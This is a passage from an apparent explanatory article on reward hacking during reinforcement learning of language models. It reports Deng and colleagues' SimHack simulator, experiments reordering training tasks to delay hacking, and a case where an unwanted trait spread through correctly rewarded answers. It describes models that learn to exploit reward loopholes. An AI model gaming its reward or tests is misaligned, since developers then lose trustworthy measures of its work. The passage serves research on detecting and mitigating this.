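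Every rewarded answer in this experiment was correct, so a stricter grader would not have helped. Premise four is about hacks that get the reward, but here an unwanted habit spread through answers that deserved the reward. The researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward, but they didn't test this, and it could reduce performance by discouraging the model from following good suggestions. The 25% condition suggests that changing the training data so that the trait no longer predicts success might also work.

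### Changing the order of the tasks

The order of the tasks matters in reinforcement learning because each update changes the model that attempts the next task. It makes no difference if a developer filters the outputs for each task separately. Reordering the tasks therefore affects premise one by changing how training differs from filtering.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack, their simulator of hacking during training, to compare possible orders before training with any of them. They designed several by hand, chose the four with the most promising predictions and used them to train real models. They also trained models with four simpler orders: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last.

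With the four selected orders, it took 96.6% more steps on average for hacking to take over than with the simpler orders. Part of that gain may come from a weak comparison, since one of the simpler orders deliberately put hack-prone problems first. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual onset of hacking was 0.79.

The delay did not appear to reduce accuracy. Before hacking took over, the selected orders raised the rate of correct, hack-free answers by a relative 4.7%, which would take a 40% rate to about 42%. The developer's main added work is doing the earlier training runs that the simulator learns from and labeling the hacks in them. Reordering leaves the loophole open, so a developer who wants to avoid the hack still has to notice it and stop training in time.

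Training on the easiest problems first, a common practice, led to hacking sooner than many of the other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hardest problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with any hack the model has discovered. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking. The two results are compatible if easy problems help by providing honest answers that compete with hacks, which stops once the model has moved on to the hard problems.
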